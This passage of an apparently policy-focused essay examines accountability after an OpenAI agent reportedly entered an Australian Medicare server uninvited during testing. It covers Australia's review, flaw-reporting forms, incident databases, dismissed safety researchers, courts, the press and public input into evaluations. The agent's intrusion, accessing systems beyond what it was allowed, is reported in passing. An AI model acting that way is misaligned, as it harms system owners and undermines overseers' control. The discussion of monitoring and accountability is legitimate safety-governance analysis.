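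OpenAI did change its conduct. Kwon said it now monitors models in real time during testing, with an alarm for unexpected internet contact. He said this let OpenAI notify the state of New South Wales of another intrusion within 48 hours. This is OpenAI's own account, but the state could easily have contradicted it.

### What followed

The government had already ordered a rapid review. Under the *Terms of Reference* from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the review was to examine whether existing laws and information-sharing arrangements were adequate. The department worked with several agencies, including Services Australia, which was therefore helping to review its own part of the response.

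On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations but did not publish the findings behind them. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation that the government "consider" mandatory reports with a deadline. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no duty to report and set no start date. Albanese went further than the recommendations and promised a regulator that could evaluate models and impose significant penalties. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

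The review also asked officials to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model does harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Having to prove that someone intended the harm is the main obstacle to using ordinary hacking laws against a developer, and prosecutors might not have to do so under the new offence. The main difficulty would instead be deciding which steps are reasonable, and evaluation results would be obvious evidence.

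OpenAI is unlikely to face any legal penalty for the Medicare breach. The federal police told an inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The victim was a government agency, so the government could have reported it.

| Forum | What it could ask | Its judgment | Consequence for OpenAI by early December |
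|---|---|---|---|
| Readers of OpenAI's published apology | Nothing that OpenAI had to answer | Public opinion | Damage to its reputation |
| Parliamentary committee | Questions in public, but not to Altman | "Utterly unacceptable", in the chair's words | None directly |
| Government review | Questions in private | Recommendations without published findings | None yet |
| Police and courts | Nothing, because no case began | None | None |

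The government also had to account for its handling of the breach. On 23 November a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at Senator Fatima Payman's request. Information Age used them to show that the prime minister's office had learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. The documents came out two months after the public announcement, but outsiders could use them to separate the government's delay from OpenAI's. Nobody has published a comparable record of OpenAI's discussions between 12 August and 10 September.

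### Reporting a flaw from outside

Members of the public also find faults in AI systems, but often don't know whom to tell. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. Only three let people report anonymously. One form has seven fields and another has 53. Recipients don't usually pass reports on, so someone who finds a flaw in many companies' models has to report it to each company separately.

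The researchers built an open-source form that begins with a few questions about the type of problem and then shows only the relevant fields. It has 17 to 30 fields, six of them required. The reporter can keep the finished report or send it to several developers, security bodies and databases at once. The report is in a standard format that the recipients' software can read.

In summer 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some tried the form by reporting real flaws they had found earlier. Those who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted more detail, such as the exact model version and whether the person had used the website or another company's product. The consultation is good evidence of what the form should ask. However, developers can still ignore a complete report, and researchers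 would have to compare repair times to learn whether the form gets flaws fixed sooner.

Sending one report to several recipients could have helped in the Medicare case. If OpenAI had copied its email to Australia's cyber intelligence agency and the AI Safety Institute, the agency might have known five days earlier and the institute nine days earlier.

Reporting can also be legally risky. In most countries it is a crime to possess sexual images of children, whatever the reason, so a researcher who saves a model's output as proof could break the law. Only one of the 12 systems gave guidance on this. A developer's safe harbour only promises that the company won't sue or ban a researcher, so the police could still act. Researchers therefore also need legal protection, with conditions such as taking no more data than necessary and reporting the flaw promptly.

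The Australian review recommended exploring protection for people and companies that disclose AI incidents, modelled on the country's "limited use" rules. These restrict what agencies may do with information that a company volunteers about a cyberattack. This seems a good compromise because companies would have less reason to hide incidents, and officials could still punish the underlying conduct if they proved it with other evidence. Full immunity would be too generous, since a careless company could escape every penalty by reporting the incident.

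### What incident databases leave out

Several public databases collect AI incidents, including the AI Incident Database and one run by the OECD. They help researchers find similar cases and give journalists a record to check a company's claims against. But they can include only incidents that someone has noticed and made public, so for 97 days no public database could have listed the Medicare breach.

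The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of how often AI causes harm. Suppose 100 incidents happen in one year and a database records 5 per cent of them. The next year, 50 happen, but better reporting means the database records 20 per cent. The number of new entries rises from five to ten even though the number of incidents halves. The database also doesn't record how many times people used the systems without trouble, so nobody can calculate a rate from it.

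Comparing two incident databases can show roughly how many incidents both have missed. If one lists 60 incidents, another lists 50, and 20 appear in both, the second contains a third of the incidents in the first. If it also contains a third of all incidents, there were about 150 in total, of which 60 are in neither database. This assumes that incidents enter the two databases independently. If both rely on the same newspapers, they will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. Researchers also have to recognise the same incident in both, which is harder when each database classifies harms in its own way, as Longpre and colleagues found. A common format would make such estimates easier, even if it brought in no new reports.

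### Staff who speak to evaluators

Employees may know about an incident long before it is recorded in a database. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information during outside work on safety.

OpenAI has a legitimate interest in confidentiality. Evaluators get access to secrets on agreed terms, and if individual employees could override those terms, the company might tell both employees and evaluators less. A well-meaning employee can also reveal a security weakness or a customer's data.

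The dismissed researchers argue that the terms of OpenAI's November arrangements for embedded evaluators make it easy for the company to hide whatever it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access, and that nobody had a good answer.

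Their involvement in an embarrassing investigation is a reason to examine the dismissals closely, but it doesn't prove retaliation. An outsider would need to know what the three shared, whether a clear rule forbade it, and how OpenAI had treated similar disclosures that had nothing to do with safety. That information is confidential, so the public can't decide between the two accounts. An employment tribunal or a regulator could decide if it had the power to see the evidence.

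Even a justified dismissal can discourage other employees from talking to evaluators if they don't know what they are allowed to say. Developers could reduce this effect by writing down, before an evaluation starts, what staff may tell evaluators without asking permission. A neutral person outside the company could settle doubtful cases before anyone loses a job. The law offers only partial help. California's SB 53, for example, protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company, but it doesn't extend that protection to reports made to an outside evaluator.

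### Courts and the press

A court comes closest to meeting Bovens's whole definition, because it can reach a judgment, award damages and order a company to hand over documents. But someone has to bring a case and usually has to show harm, which is difficult when an agent copies statistics that contain no personal information. A state can instead sue on behalf of its consumers. According to Bot Mutiny, Texas has sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging among other things that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe. Such a case could test a company's safety claims against its internal evaluations, though probably years after the company made those claims.

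Reporters work faster and need no legal standing. ABC News obtained OpenAI's email to Services Australia, which let the public compare the company's apology with what it had sent. The Guardian then reported that OpenAI had used AI to help write it. But reporters can't compel an answer. They depend on leaks, documents and people willing to talk, so firings that frighten staff also make reporting harder.

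### Who decides what to test?

All of these forums judge a company after it has acted. By then, someone, usually the developer, has already decided which dangers to test for and what result is good enough. The people who will live with the system rarely have a say. Sometimes the designers haven't said who those people are, so nobody can consult them. Of the 112 papers on AI agents for social purposes that Nemkova and colleagues reviewed, 82 (73 per cent) named no place where the system would operate. Only 13 per cent of papers on institutions and social policy named a place, compared with 37 to 40 per cent of those on health and the environment. These figures may miss papers that name a place only after the abstract.

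Companies have experimented with asking the public how AI models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public's version showed less bias across nine social categories than one trained on Anthropic's, and did equally well in language and mathematics. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for Claude 3. In 2025 OpenAI compared its written rules for its models with the views of more than 1,000 people from several countries, and changed some of the rules.

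These exercises show that large groups can produce rules specific enough to train a model on. Their effect on the companies' products was modest, and the companies decided which suggestions to accept. Participants in both exercises considered how a chatbot should behave, but they were not asked which catastrophic risks to test for or how low a risk has to be before a company may release a model.

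The usual objection to asking the public is that most people can't judge technical risk, and this is true for many questions in evaluation. A random group of citizens can't tell whether a harness brings out a model's full ability or whether a monitor misses half of all attacks. Even specialists greatly overestimated how many beginners would succeed in the 2025 biology trial, and there is no reason to expect the public to do better.

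How much risk is acceptable isn't a technical question. Suppose a government agency uses an agent to screen benefit claims. With one setting, it wrongly rejects 50 eligible people in every 10,000 claims and approves 10 who don't qualify. With another, it wrongly rejects 10 and approves 50. Engineers can measure both error rates, but they can't work out from their training which setting is better. Claimants and taxpayers have at least as much right to an opinion, and claimants may know something the engineers don't, such as how long an appeal takes.

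The Medicare breach shows the same difference. Services Australia's security staff rated its impact as low because the agent had taken no personal data. The prime minister agreed that it was minor for privacy but still called it "unacceptable". They accepted the same facts, but the prime minister also gave weight to an AI system entering a government server uninvited. A developer that grades its agents' misbehaviour by severity also has to decide what to give weight to, and normally decides alone.

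The reply to the objection has a limit, because people can't decide whether to accept a risk without knowing roughly how large it is. For the worst dangers, experts' estimates may differ by a factor of 100. A citizens' panel can't settle that disagreement, but it could decide what to do about it, for example by telling developers to act on the higher estimate until they have better evidence. The panel would also need briefings from experts who disagree with each other, since whoever writes the briefing can steer its decision.

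For a panel's criteria to count, developers would have to explain to someone who could impose a penalty how they had used the criteria and why they had rejected any. Australia's planned regulator could fill that role. According to Bot Mutiny, the government is considering six obligations for AI companies, including independent evaluation of their models, but none gives the public a say in what evaluators test.
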